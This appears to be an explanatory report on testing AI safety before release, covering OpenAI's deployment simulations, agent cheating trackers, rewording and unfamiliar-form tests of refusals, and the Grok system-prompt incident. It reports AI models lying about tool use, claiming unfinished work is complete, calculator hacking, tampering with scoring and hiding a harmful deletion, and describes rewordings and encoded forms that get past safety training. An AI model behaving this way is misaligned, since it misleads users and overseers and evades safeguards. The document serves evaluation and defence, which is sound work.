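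With f, P and Q as before, the simulation estimates the new model's failure rate on the old traffic, Σ P(x) f(x), but users will experience its failure rate on the traffic after release, Σ Q(x) f(x). The forecast can be wrong either because the prompts change or because the model behaves differently in the simulation than in the product.

Evaluation awareness could cause the second kind of error, but replayed chats seem to trigger little of it. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed chats as tests, close to the 5.4% for real conversations, and metagaming was about as rare in both. This is encouraging, but Santos-Grueiro's bound requires the best possible guesser, and a better guesser than GPT-5.2 might notice differences between the two sets of transcripts.

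### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four successive models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered its final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. It made the forecasts for the earlier models retrospectively.

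The simulation did best at predicting the direction of large changes. In the harmful-content categories that the Challenging Prompts test also covers, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts for 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where no model had failed any test prompt, so the test could not detect a change. Over all 27 changes, large and small, the simulation's advantage was much smaller, with 20 right against 16 for Challenging Prompts. The overall comparison matters because nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot.

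The forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 over 60 pairs of category and model. This was measured on a logarithmic scale, where forecasting 2 for an observed 4 is as large an error as forecasting 200 for an observed 400. The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some failures occur a few times per 100,000 replies and others several hundred times, so any method that puts the categories in roughly the right order will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 had.

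The team had registered the hypothesis that its simulation's forecasts would be more accurate than assuming unchanged rates, and the data did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score, which measured how surprising the observed counts were given each forecast, was no better. Before the result became final, the team found and corrected a copying error in one of GPT-5.2's rates that had favoured the simulation.

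Five of the categories give an idea of the range. The figures are failures per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Stating facts it has reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
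| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method is meant for cases like lying about tools, where the rate tripled and the simulation forecast the rise almost exactly. Anyone relying on the old rate would have missed it. Calculator hacking also tripled, but the simulation forecast a steep fall. It predicted 17 cases per million replies and there were 352, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The old rate was too low by a factor of about 3.

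The simulation was more accurate than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. An error of that size would rarely change a decision about a low-stakes use. The occasional error of ten or twenty times could, and the forecast doesn't show which category will have one. A forecast of a large change is therefore worth investigating, but it is weak evidence that an old problem has gone away.

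The audit for new misbehaviour did better than the forecast on calculator hacking. The team ran the audit retrospectively on a simulation of GPT-5.1, the first model to show the behaviour, and found that it would have revealed the problem before release. But calculator hacking was fairly common in GPT-5.1, so this one success is limited evidence that the audit would find a rarer problem.

### Where the large errors came from

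A forecast of a new model's behavior may be wrong because people use the model differently or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. Williams and colleagues measured both effects after GPT-5.4's release, when they had real prompts from its users. They replayed those prompts to GPT-5.4 in the simulator and compared the results with what it had done in real use. The prompts and the model were the same in both cases, so any systematic difference had to come from the simulated environment. To measure the effect of the change in prompts, they kept the simulator and the model fixed and compared replies to the old prompts with replies to the new ones.

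Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect simulator, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software in the real product, which they have since fixed. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web search returns different results from one week to the next, and a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each depending on files that earlier calls have changed. The testers also can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, since it might do the damage they are trying to forecast.

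In a trial on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, another language model simulated the agent's tools. This simulator could use the original session, a copy of the code from the same date, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A separate model then compared real and simulated continuations and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources. When the simulator had all of them, the rate was 49.5%, about what guessing would give. In its December account, OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can still reveal a test and that models are getting better at spotting them, so this result may not last.

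The effect of changing prompts may not stay small either. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out a few months apart and did broadly the same job for the same kind of user. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show what would happen if a model gained very different abilities or tools. They also found that in the typical category, the failure rate varied more over the weeks a single model was in use than between one model and the next. Updates to the developer's standing instructions may account for some of this variation, but the variation suggests that testers should replay the most recent conversations they have.

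### What the simulation cannot see

Rare failures are the largest gap in these measurements. The researchers calculated that their audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only above a rate of 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000 replies. The calculation assumes that the audit notices every kind of misbehaviour with at least ten cases in the sample. At that rate the sample would contain 20 cases on average, and the chance of fewer than ten is 0.5%. If a model gives 10 million replies a day, a new failure just under the threshold would happen almost 300 times a day. OpenAI's summary gives a lower limit for what the simulation can measure, 1 in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, so estimating its rate requires extrapolation or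 a deliberate search.

The study left out business accounts, programs that call the model directly, the coding product Codex (apart from the separate trial on staff sessions), conversations with attached files, and ChatGPT's Temporary Chats. It also left out users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. People may well choose a temporary chat for their most sensitive questions, so the missing conversations probably differ from the rest. A hospital that builds its own product on the model can't assume that ChatGPT's failure rates apply to it.

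The simulations can also miss failures that develop over long interactions. Each simulation stops after one new reply, and the older model wrote all the earlier replies in the conversation. If the new model tends to go wrong gradually, over twenty of its own replies, the simulation will miss most of the process. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts concerned ordinary chat. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using a model trained for long tasks, it failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI suspended access until it had built new tests and monitoring.

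Every rate also depends on the grader. To identify a deliberate falsehood, the grader reads the model's chain of thought, which works only while models write out their reasoning legibly. Graders make errors in both directions. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its counts of cheating by models as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. When GPT-5.5 did worse than its predecessor on some measures in production-like traffic, OpenAI thought false alarms by the grader might be responsible. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, replied that a developer with no time to investigate such a flaw has to assume the worst case, which seems right for a high-stakes use.

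### A version that outsiders can run

Only the developer has the private conversations that the full method needs, so Williams and colleagues also tried it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations to each of three models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. The researchers also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category. They were right 63.9% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

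Outsiders usually can't see a model's full chain of thought. Without it, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1 times, a difference small enough to be chance. So an independent auditor can form a rough idea of which failures are common without the developer's help. It is unclear whether this works for other companies' models, because WildChat's users were talking to older versions of ChatGPT. The study also didn't include tests on agents.

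### Rates in chosen scenarios

Most safety figures that companies and newspapers publish are of a different kind. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, ranks 20 models by how often their agents cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces and runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary to reach a goal. In one case, an agent that had to free space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

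OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the high end of the list, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data.

These percentages are averages over situations that Gray Swan chose, and a user's own tasks may seldom resemble them. If one task in 1,000 offered a similar opportunity to cheat, and the models never cheated otherwise, Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat on 628 tasks in a million and GPT-6.2 Astra on 8. If one task in ten offered the opportunity, the figures would be 62,800 and 800. The ratio between the models stays the same, so scenario tests are useful for choosing between them, but the number of incidents depends on how often tasks offer an opportunity to cheat, which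 the tracker does not measure.

Measured rates also depend on which scenarios a test uses. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that CheatBench, a similar test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a cheating rate of 11%. Gray Swan's figure is 4.1%, and both could be right. In both tests, Opus 5.5 cheated much less than most of its rivals, and this agreement is better evidence about the model than either percentage.

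Even a low scenario rate adds up because an agent may have many opportunities to cheat each day, as Gray Swan points out in comments quoted in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). If an agent has 100 independent opportunities in a day and a 0.8% chance of cheating on each, it has a 55% chance of cheating at least once that day. To turn a scenario rate into an expected number of incidents, a company needs to know how many opportunities its own agents meet, which it can estimate by sampling the records of their work.

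## Testing whether a change of wording changes behaviour

Replaying real conversations tests a model on wordings that people have already used. But most requests appear only once, so the results don't show whether the model would have behaved differently if the user had worded the request another way. In a rewording test, the tester writes the same request in many ways and checks whether the failure rate differs between wordings by more than chance would explain.

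### Running the test

The tester first fixes what the request means and which replies count as failures. For the pharmacy assistant, the request might be for the maximum daily dose of a particular painkiller, and a failure is any dose above the printed maximum. The tester then writes rewordings of several types:

| Type of change | Example |
|---|---|
| None | What is the maximum daily dose of this painkiller? |
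| Format | QUESTION: maximum daily dose, this painkiller |
| Typos | Whats the maxium daly dose of this painkiler? |
| Tone | Just tell me the maximum daily dose of this painkiller. I'm sick of asking. |
| Framing | Suppose a customer wanted the maximum daily dose of this painkiller. What would you tell them? |
| Language variety | Abeg, wetin be the highest dose of this painkiller wey person fit take for one day? (Nigerian Pidgin) |

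Someone who hasn't seen the results should check that each version of the prompt still asks for the same thing. Typos and formatting seldom change the meaning, but tone and framing can. If an angry version hints that the customer wants to take an overdose, the assistant should answer it differently.

The model then answers each wording several times, because its replies to the same wording also vary. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a paper on refusals, reports that the average rate of flipped refusal decisions between runs rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. A single reply agreed with the verdict from repeated replies 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends at least three replies per prompt. Three replies may be enough to show what a model usually does, but a wording that draws a bad reply 5% of the time will still pass all three tries in 86% of tests.

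Suppose the pharmacy's tester tries ten wordings and collects 20 replies to each:

| Wordings | Failures in 20 replies | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Eight of the ten | 0 each | 0% |
| One | 1 | 5% |
| One | 9 | 45% |

There are 10 failures in 200 replies, so the mean failure rate is 5%. Even if every wording had the same 5% failure probability, the ten measured rates would differ by luck. Their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, would be about

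√(0.05 × 0.95 / 20) = 0.049

or 4.9 percentage points. The observed standard deviation comes from adding up the squared distances of the ten rates from the mean, dividing by nine and taking the square root:

√((8 × 0.05² + 0² + 0.40²) / 9) = 0.141

That is about 14 percentage points, nearly three times what chance would give. Almost all of the excess comes from one wording. If that wording's true failure probability were 5%, the chance of nine or more failures in 20 replies would be about 1 in 5 million.

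A tester who tried only one of the ten wordings would most likely have missed the problem. The tester would have reported a failure rate of 0% for eight of the wordings, 5% for one and 45% for another. Collecting 200 replies to the chosen wording instead of 20 would not have helped much, because the problem was in a wording the tester hadn't tried.

The mean of 5% is also uncertain, because another ten wordings might have included no bad ones, or three. Its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is 14.1/√10, or about 4.5 percentage points. A tester who treats the 200 replies as independent will miss this variation between wordings and calculate a standard error of only 1.5 points. With the same number of replies, the tester could estimate the mean better by trying more wordings fewer times each, but would then find it harder to tell which wordings are bad.

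The 5% also does not predict the failure rate in use, because the test weights every wording equally, however few customers use it. Before acting on the 45%, the tester should collect fresh replies to that wording, since the worst of ten results is often partly due to bad luck. The eight wordings with no failures also call for caution, because zero failures in 20 replies is consistent with a failure probability as high as 14%.

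### Early results on accuracy

Researchers first studied rewording by measuring its effect on accuracy. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues varied the separators, capital letters and spacing in test prompts. According to a summary in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025), these changes produced large differences in accuracy, including in larger models. A format that worked well for one model did not reliably work well for another.

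Salinas and Morstatter tested ChatGPT and three sizes of Llama 2 on 11 classification tasks, such as detecting sarcasm. Adding a space to the end of each prompt changed more than 500 of ChatGPT's 11,000 answers but lowered its accuracy only from 78.6% to 78.4%, because the gains and losses almost cancelled out. In a safety test, a similarly stable average could hide a change in which users got dangerous replies. The researchers set the temperature to 0 to make answers repeatable, but this doesn't always work, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

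A later experiment suggests that the scoring caused much of the apparent sensitivity. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models questions from six standard tests, putting each question into 12 differently worded templates. When software scored the answers by rigid rules, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on one set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. The researchers then had another language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. Gemma's accuracy now averaged about 90%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point across templates. The model had often given the right answer in a form that the rules didn't recognise.

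This is a serious objection to the early figures, but it applies mainly to averages. Hua and colleagues also had people grade 600 answers from each of the six tests, covering 50 questions in all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, a user could get a right or a wrong answer depending on the template, although the model's overall score hardly moved. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it doesn't establish how steady refusals or honesty are.

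The labels on answer options can also create an apparent moral preference. Oh and Demberg repeated an experiment in which models decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. When they changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 7B often reversed its choices. The original experiment had also distributed the victims' characteristics unevenly between the two labels, so a model that favoured one label would seem to favour a group such as the elderly. With balanced scenarios, some models showed no clear preference on several of the characteristics. The same models were accurate and consistent under rewording when the scenario contained no dilemma. A choice that changes with the labels may therefore mean only that the model had no stable preference. That is less worrying when the decision is a close call than when the model should always follow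 a rule.

### Results on safety behaviour

Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, tested refusals in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, two OpenAI models that are now several generations old. He first checked that one model refused each of 66 requests and the other each of 65, most of them for malicious software or text to go with it. He then changed each request in 25 ways, for example by giving the model a role or making the question conditional, and graded the 3,274 replies by hand.

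GPT-4o gave at least partial help in 4.4% of the runs and GPT-4.1 in 5.3%. However, 27.7% of the original requests to GPT-4o and 31.8% of those to GPT-4.1 had at least one failure among their 25 variations. A single-prompt test would have recorded all of these requests as safe.

The failures were concentrated in fewer requests than chance would predict. If every variation had the same 4.4% chance of failing, about 67% of the requests to GPT-4o would have had at least one failure. The subject of a request mattered more than its wording. Requests for the text of a ransom note failed in 16% of runs on GPT-4o and 24% on GPT-4.1, while requests for working malware never failed on either model. A tester with a limited budget should therefore vary the subject of the requests as well as the wording.

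Heverin's design leaves it unclear how much of this was due to wording. He ran each variation only once, so he couldn't separate the effect of wording from chance. Some variations also changed the request itself, asking for a general description instead of something usable, and a model may reasonably agree to the milder request.

In mid-2026, participants in ARENA, a training programme in AI safety, ran a broader test as a five-day project. They gave 14 models 26 variations of each prompt from three evaluations, which measured honesty, willingness to persuade, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The variations ranged from typos to changes of sentiment. The data did not support the team's expectations that larger models would be steadier and that changes of sentiment would matter more than typos. In the sycophancy evaluation, rewording changed nearly every model's score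 by more than repeating the original prompt did. The pattern was less clear in the other two evaluations.

One type of change, presenting a request as hypothetical, did consistently raise sycophancy. The effect was stronger in less capable models, though a few old Llama models account for much of that trend. The team warned against reading too much into one result out of so many combinations. A hypothetical question may also deserve a different answer from a real one.

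A test this small would be expected to give noisy results. It used only seven original prompts, with 20 replies to each original and four to each variation. When a grader marks replies as pass or fail, four replies can only give a pass rate of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The project is therefore weak evidence that wording has little effect. It does show that measuring a moderate effect takes far more than four replies per wording. The final test run cost about $80 in model fees, so a company could easily afford a larger one.

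The wording of a grader's instructions can also change the results. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' replies to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same replies under 12 versions of the grading instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies that the grader called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while for GPT-4.1 the range was only 2.1 percentage points. The rate varied most for copyright, by up to 39.6 points, compared with 4.3 points for chemical and biological harm. Zhang had no human verdicts to compare with, so the experiment doesn't show which version was most accurate.

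If a tester uses the same grading instructions for every wording, most grading errors won't distort the comparison, because a grader that is too strict will be too strict about all of them. But an angry or misspelt prompt may get a reply in a different style, and style can affect grading. Zhang cites work by Eiras and colleagues in which small changes of style raised graders' miss rate for harmful replies by up to 24 percentage points. To guard against this, the tester can show the grader the original request with every reply, whichever wording produced it, and have people check a sample without knowing the wording.

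These objections shrink the reported effects but don't eliminate them. Researchers looking for rare failures have found rewordings that change the probability of a harmful reply by orders of magnitude, more than a slightly inconsistent grader is likely to explain.

### Test prompts that have become public

Some models behave unusually on the exact prompts that researchers use to test them. In November 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn published a scenario in which an AI stock trader is under pressure to make money and receives an illegal tip. GPT-4 often traded on the tip and then hid the reason. *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, a report from Aithos, a foundation that studies AI decision-making, describes a test that used reworded versions of this scenario. The researchers wrote 200 versions in four groups of 50, ranging from much shorter than the original to much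 longer. They ran each version and the original 100 times on each model.

The models reacted in very different ways:

| Model | Much shorter versions | Published prompt | Much longer versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 | about 0% | about 31% | very low |
| Llama 3.3 | near 0% | over 85% | high and variable |

The figures are the share of runs in which the model made the illegal trade. Somebody who tested Llama 3.3 on only one version would conclude that it nearly always breaks the law in this situation if they used the published prompt, and almost never if they used a short one. With 100 replies per version, a gap that large can't be due to chance.

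Aithos suspects that the prompt got into the training data of Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 and made them more likely to misbehave when tested on it. The usual worry is the opposite, that a model trained on a test will look safer than it is. The evidence for Aithos's explanation is weak. Qwen 3 failed about as often on rewordings of similar length as on the published prompt, so it was not reacting to the exact wording. Claude Haiku 3 and some other older models also failed most often on the published prompt and versions of similar length, and Aithos accepts that some of these models finished training too early to have been trained on it.

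Aithos offers another explanation for the older models, that this combination of length, structure and framing tends to produce failures. This could also apply to the newer models. A much shorter version may also leave out some of the pressure to trade, and so describe a slightly different situation. A developer could settle the question by training two copies of a model, one with the published scenario in its training data and one without.

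A result on one famous prompt is poor evidence of how a model treats other requests of the same kind. A tester should keep some prompts private and write new versions for each test.

### Whether people are as sensitive

Survey designers have known for decades that people's answers also depend on how a question is asked. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) compared how people and five open models responded to the same changes in instructions. One task was to rate how offensive a text was, and the other was to name the emotion it expressed. Each task had a basic instruction and nine variations. Ten people judged each text under each instruction, and each person saw only one version of the instruction for a given task. The models gave 100 answers for each combination.

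Eight of the 18 variations changed people's answers by more than chance would explain. Replacing the answer labels strongly affected both people and models. An instruction to be careful changed the emotions people chose but hardly affected the models. Li and colleagues conclude that typos and a reversed order of labels affect people less than models, but reversing the labels did change people's offensiveness ratings, and misspelt labels changed the emotions they chose.

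The comparison with people is a good reason not to demand that a model's answers never vary with wording. It has less bearing on safety rules, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a remark is offensive but not about whether a dose is lethal. A pharmacist who gave polite customers the right dose but gave a dangerous one to anyone who misspelt the drug's name would be fired, even though it is normal for people to react to wording.

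### Why prompts with the same meaning get different replies

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account. A model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, its internal state, and changes that state layer by layer before predicting the next token. Two prompts with the same meaning start with slightly different states. How much their predictions can differ depends on how far apart the states are and how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the state. To a first approximation,

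|change in log probability| ≤ (length of the gradient) × (distance between the states)

The gradient measures how strongly the log probability of a given next token responds to small changes in the state. Suppose the gradient's length is 0.02 and the distance is 70. The log probability can then change by up to 1.4, so the probability can rise or fall by a factor of about 4. A token with a probability of 1 in 1,000 could rise to about 1 in 250.

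If a model brought its internal representations of prompts with the same meaning together, the distance between them would shrink towards zero, and so would the limit on how much the output could change. Liu and Chu found that an image classifier does something like this, moving pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers. Language models instead moved equivalent prompts further apart. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. Forcing the distance to zero at a chosen layer made the model less sensitive to wording.

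They also found that typos moved the model's internal state furthest, stray spaces and capitals moved it less, and synonyms moved it least. A typo often splits a word into different tokens, so the model receives quite different input even though a person would hardly notice the change. A tester who uses only fluent paraphrases may therefore miss the changes that affect the model most.

The account explains how a model can be sensitive to wording, but it is less good at explaining when a model will fail. A high limit allows a large change in probability but doesn't cause one, because the states can move apart in a direction that doesn't affect the prediction. The comparison with the image classifier is uneven because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's states to a common length before measuring distances, but didn't scale the states used for the figure of 70. That figure may therefore partly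 reflect states that get longer from layer to layer. The experiment that forced the distance to zero was likely to succeed, since it removed the difference that later layers would have acted on. All 11 models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, the analysis covers one token at a time, and none of the tasks concerned safety.

### Changing the standing instructions

A developer's standing instructions are part of every prompt, so their wording can affect every user. They can also make a model look safer without improving its judgement. A model might refuse harmful requests more often because it is better at telling them from harmless ones, or because it refuses more of everything. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) separates these two effects. As the title indicates, changing the standing instructions mostly had the second effect.

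One version of the instructions might lead a model to refuse 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, while a stricter version might lead it to refuse 97% and 25%. In the standard theory of signal detection, both versions distinguish the two kinds of request about equally well, and the stricter one just has a lower threshold for refusing. A rewording test can detect this if it includes harmless requests in the same styles, but not if it counts only refusals of harmful requests.

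In July 2025, a few lines of standing instructions caused Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, to post antisemitic replies, praise Hitler and call itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a software update accidentally added old instructions to Grok's prompt, where they stayed for 16 hours until the company switched the bot off. According to xAI, the underlying language model had not changed.

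xAI's engineers removed instructions and ran experiments to find which ones were responsible, much as a tester compares versions of a prompt. They identified three. One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending politically correct people. Another told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. Together, xAI said, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever views were already in a thread, including hate speech.

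The three lines asked Grok for different behaviour rather than just rewording its existing instructions. But none of them asked for hate speech, and on a thread about gardening they might have made the bot chatty at worst. The harm came from combining them with extremist posts, so a tester who tried them only on friendly posts would probably have missed it.

The explanation comes from xAI itself, and other changes at the time make it harder to check. PolitiFact reported that over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions, telling it to assume that media opinions were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI linked Grok's apparent shift to the right to a change in its instructions, and told Fortune (2025) that such changes can quickly alter a chatbot's behaviour without a full update. An outsider can't tell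 how much each change contributed, but both explanations attribute the behaviour to the standing instructions, and neither requires a change to the model itself.

xAI said that it normally tests Grok with its standing instructions before release, against the kinds of users found on X. Those tests could not cover lines that a later update added by accident. A company can reduce this risk by recording the full prompt that its software actually sends to the model, comparing it automatically with the version it tested, and repeating the rewording test whenever the two differ.

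## Testing prompts unlike those used in safety training

Most rewordings of a request probably take a form that safety training covered. But the pharmacy assistant may receive questions in a rare language or a hospital's own shorthand, which its safety training barely covered. It may still understand them, because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A tester therefore needs to know whether the model's good behaviour extends to unfamiliar prompts as far as its competence does.

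### Why a tester must measure both

A model that can't understand a prompt will appear safe when tested on it. *LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* reports that GPT-4.1 mini gave no harmful replies to harmful requests rewritten in a form it had never learned. It also got every exam question in that form wrong, so the lack of harmful replies was no evidence that its safety training worked on such prompts.

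When a model has to understand a request to do harm, the failure rate is roughly a product:

share of harmful replies = share of requests understood × share of understood requests it helps with

Suppose a model understands 10% of the harmful requests in some language and helps with half of those, so a tester measures a failure rate of 5%. If the next version understands 90% of the requests and still helps with half of those it understands, the failure rate will be 45%, even though the safety training is no worse. A low failure rate in a language that a model barely understands is therefore a poor reason to trust a more fluent successor.

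The product doesn't cover failures that take no skill. For example, if the pharmacy assistant misreads a question, it may accidentally state a dangerous dose.

The tester needs to measure the model's competence and its failure rate on both ordinary and unfamiliar prompts. If competence falls sharply on the unfamiliar prompts, a low failure rate there doesn't show whether the good behaviour has carried over. If competence holds and the failure rate jumps, the good behaviour has not carried over. The tester should compare competence with competence and failure rate with failure rate across the two kinds of prompt, because a percentage point of exam accuracy is not equivalent to a percentage point of harmful replies.

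### The asymmetry experiment

The researchers made this comparison in 2026 on eight models, four small and open and four commercial. They used a fixed rule to rewrite each prompt into a form outside normal language while keeping all of its content. Most of the models were about as useful on the rewritten prompts as on the originals but behaved much worse. The researchers named this pattern "alignment–utility asymmetry".

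Five of the models first learned the new form through fine-tuning, which is further training on a relatively small set of examples. The other three learned it from a long block of examples in the prompt, with no change to the models themselves. Each model then answered, in both forms, 100 harmful requests and three sets of 100 exam questions on general knowledge, science and mathematics. Two other language models graded the replies to the harmful requests from 1 to 5, and a reply counted as a failure only if both graders gave it at least 3.

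| Model | Harmful replies, ordinary form | Harmful replies, rewritten form | Exam scores in the rewritten form |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.3% | 74.3% | At most 10 points lower |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7% | 67.7% | No lower |
| Gemma 7B | 18.7% | 69.7% | At most 14 points lower |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.7% | 67.0% | 70 points lower in mathematics |
| Mistral 7B | 80.3% | 78.0% | At most 6 points lower |
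| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.3% | 43.0% | Within about 7 points |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0% | 12.0% | High in science and mathematics, lower in general knowledge |

The figures are averages over three runs, all taken after fine-tuning had taught the models the new form. Fine-tuning had already made GPT-4.1 mini less safe, raising its failure rate on ordinary requests from 0% to 13.3%.

Some models did not fit the pattern. Qwen2.5 lost almost all its ability to do mathematics in the new form. Mistral already complied with most harmful requests written in ordinary English, so its behaviour had little room to get worse. GPT-5.3 Instant, the eighth model, complied with only 1% of the rewritten requests and answered 70% of them with refusals in ordinary English rather than the new form.

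The researchers also tried Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, but the service returned empty replies to the rewritten prompts. They attribute this to a change in the provider's filtering. Such a filter makes the system safer, but it also hides how the model would have behaved without it.

The test sets were small. With 100 questions, sampling error has a standard deviation of up to 5 percentage points, so the smaller changes in exam scores mean little. The rises of 40 to 64 points in harmful replies are far too large to be sampling error. Expanding the set of harmful requests to 300 barely changed the results for three of the models, but the 200 added requests were rewritten versions of the original 100, so they covered no new subjects. A separate test is better evidence because it covered a wider range of harms. In that test, GPT-4.1 mini's failure rate rose from 20% to 67% and Gemini's from 1%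 to 23%.

### How much the harmful examples contributed

A more serious objection is that part of the rise could come from teaching the models to misbehave in the new form. In the main runs, 10% of the examples were harmful requests with harmful answers.

The researchers repeated some runs with only harmless examples in the prompt. Llama 3 8B still gave harmful replies to 40.3% of the rewritten requests, against 1.7% of the ordinary ones. Gemini's rate rose only from 1% to 11%, so most of its increase in the main run depended on the harmful examples. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate rose from 0% to 28%, more than it did with harmful examples, perhaps because those examples had made it more likely to refuse.

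The asymmetry therefore occurs even without harmful examples, but its size varies greatly between models. The figures of 43.0% for Gemini and 74.3% for GPT-4.1 mini come from runs that included harmful examples, so they do not measure the effect of an unfamiliar form alone.

Exam questions differ from harmful requests in ways other than harmfulness. To remove these differences, the researchers wrote a harmless twin for each harmful request. For example, they paired a request for an article on trafficking endangered species with a request for one on protecting them. When the requests were rewritten, four of the fine-tuned models completed 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points fewer of the harmless ones, while their rates of harmful replies rose by 51 to 64 points. This comparison is stronger evidence than the exam scores because both sets of requests ask for the same kind of writing.

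Exam scores can also underestimate what a model understands. The researchers added noise to the rewritten prompts until Llama 3 8B scored close to zero on all three exams. It still gave harmful replies to 45% of the harmful requests and, according to a human check, coherently answered 28% of their harmless twins. A model can follow the gist of a request without reading it accurately enough to choose the right exam answer. Testers should therefore measure competence with tasks about as demanding as the harmful requests, because harder tasks may make a dangerous model appear unable to read those requests.

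### Beyond refusing harmful requests

The effect also appeared in two kinds of behaviour that don't involve refusal. On a sycophancy test, Gemini 3 Flash sided with the user's stated opinion over the better-supported answer in 52.0% of cases in ordinary English and 68.7% in the rewritten form. GPT-4.1 mini's rate rose from 56.0% to 70.3%.

The other test measured stereotyping. One question asked whether a janitor or a professor had done better at high school but gave no evidence, so the right answer was that nobody can tell. Gemini chose the stereotyped answer to 2.0% of such questions in ordinary English and 15.7% in the rewritten form, while GPT-4.1 mini's rate rose from 7.3% to 28.7%. Both tests used models that had seen harmful examples, so the results don't show how much of the change would occur without those examples.

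The gap was much smaller in three-turn conversations. After learning the form from harmless examples, Llama 3 8B failed in 12.7% of the ordinary conversations and 15.3% of the rewritten ones. A gap measured on single requests may therefore be a poor predictor of the gap in longer conversations.

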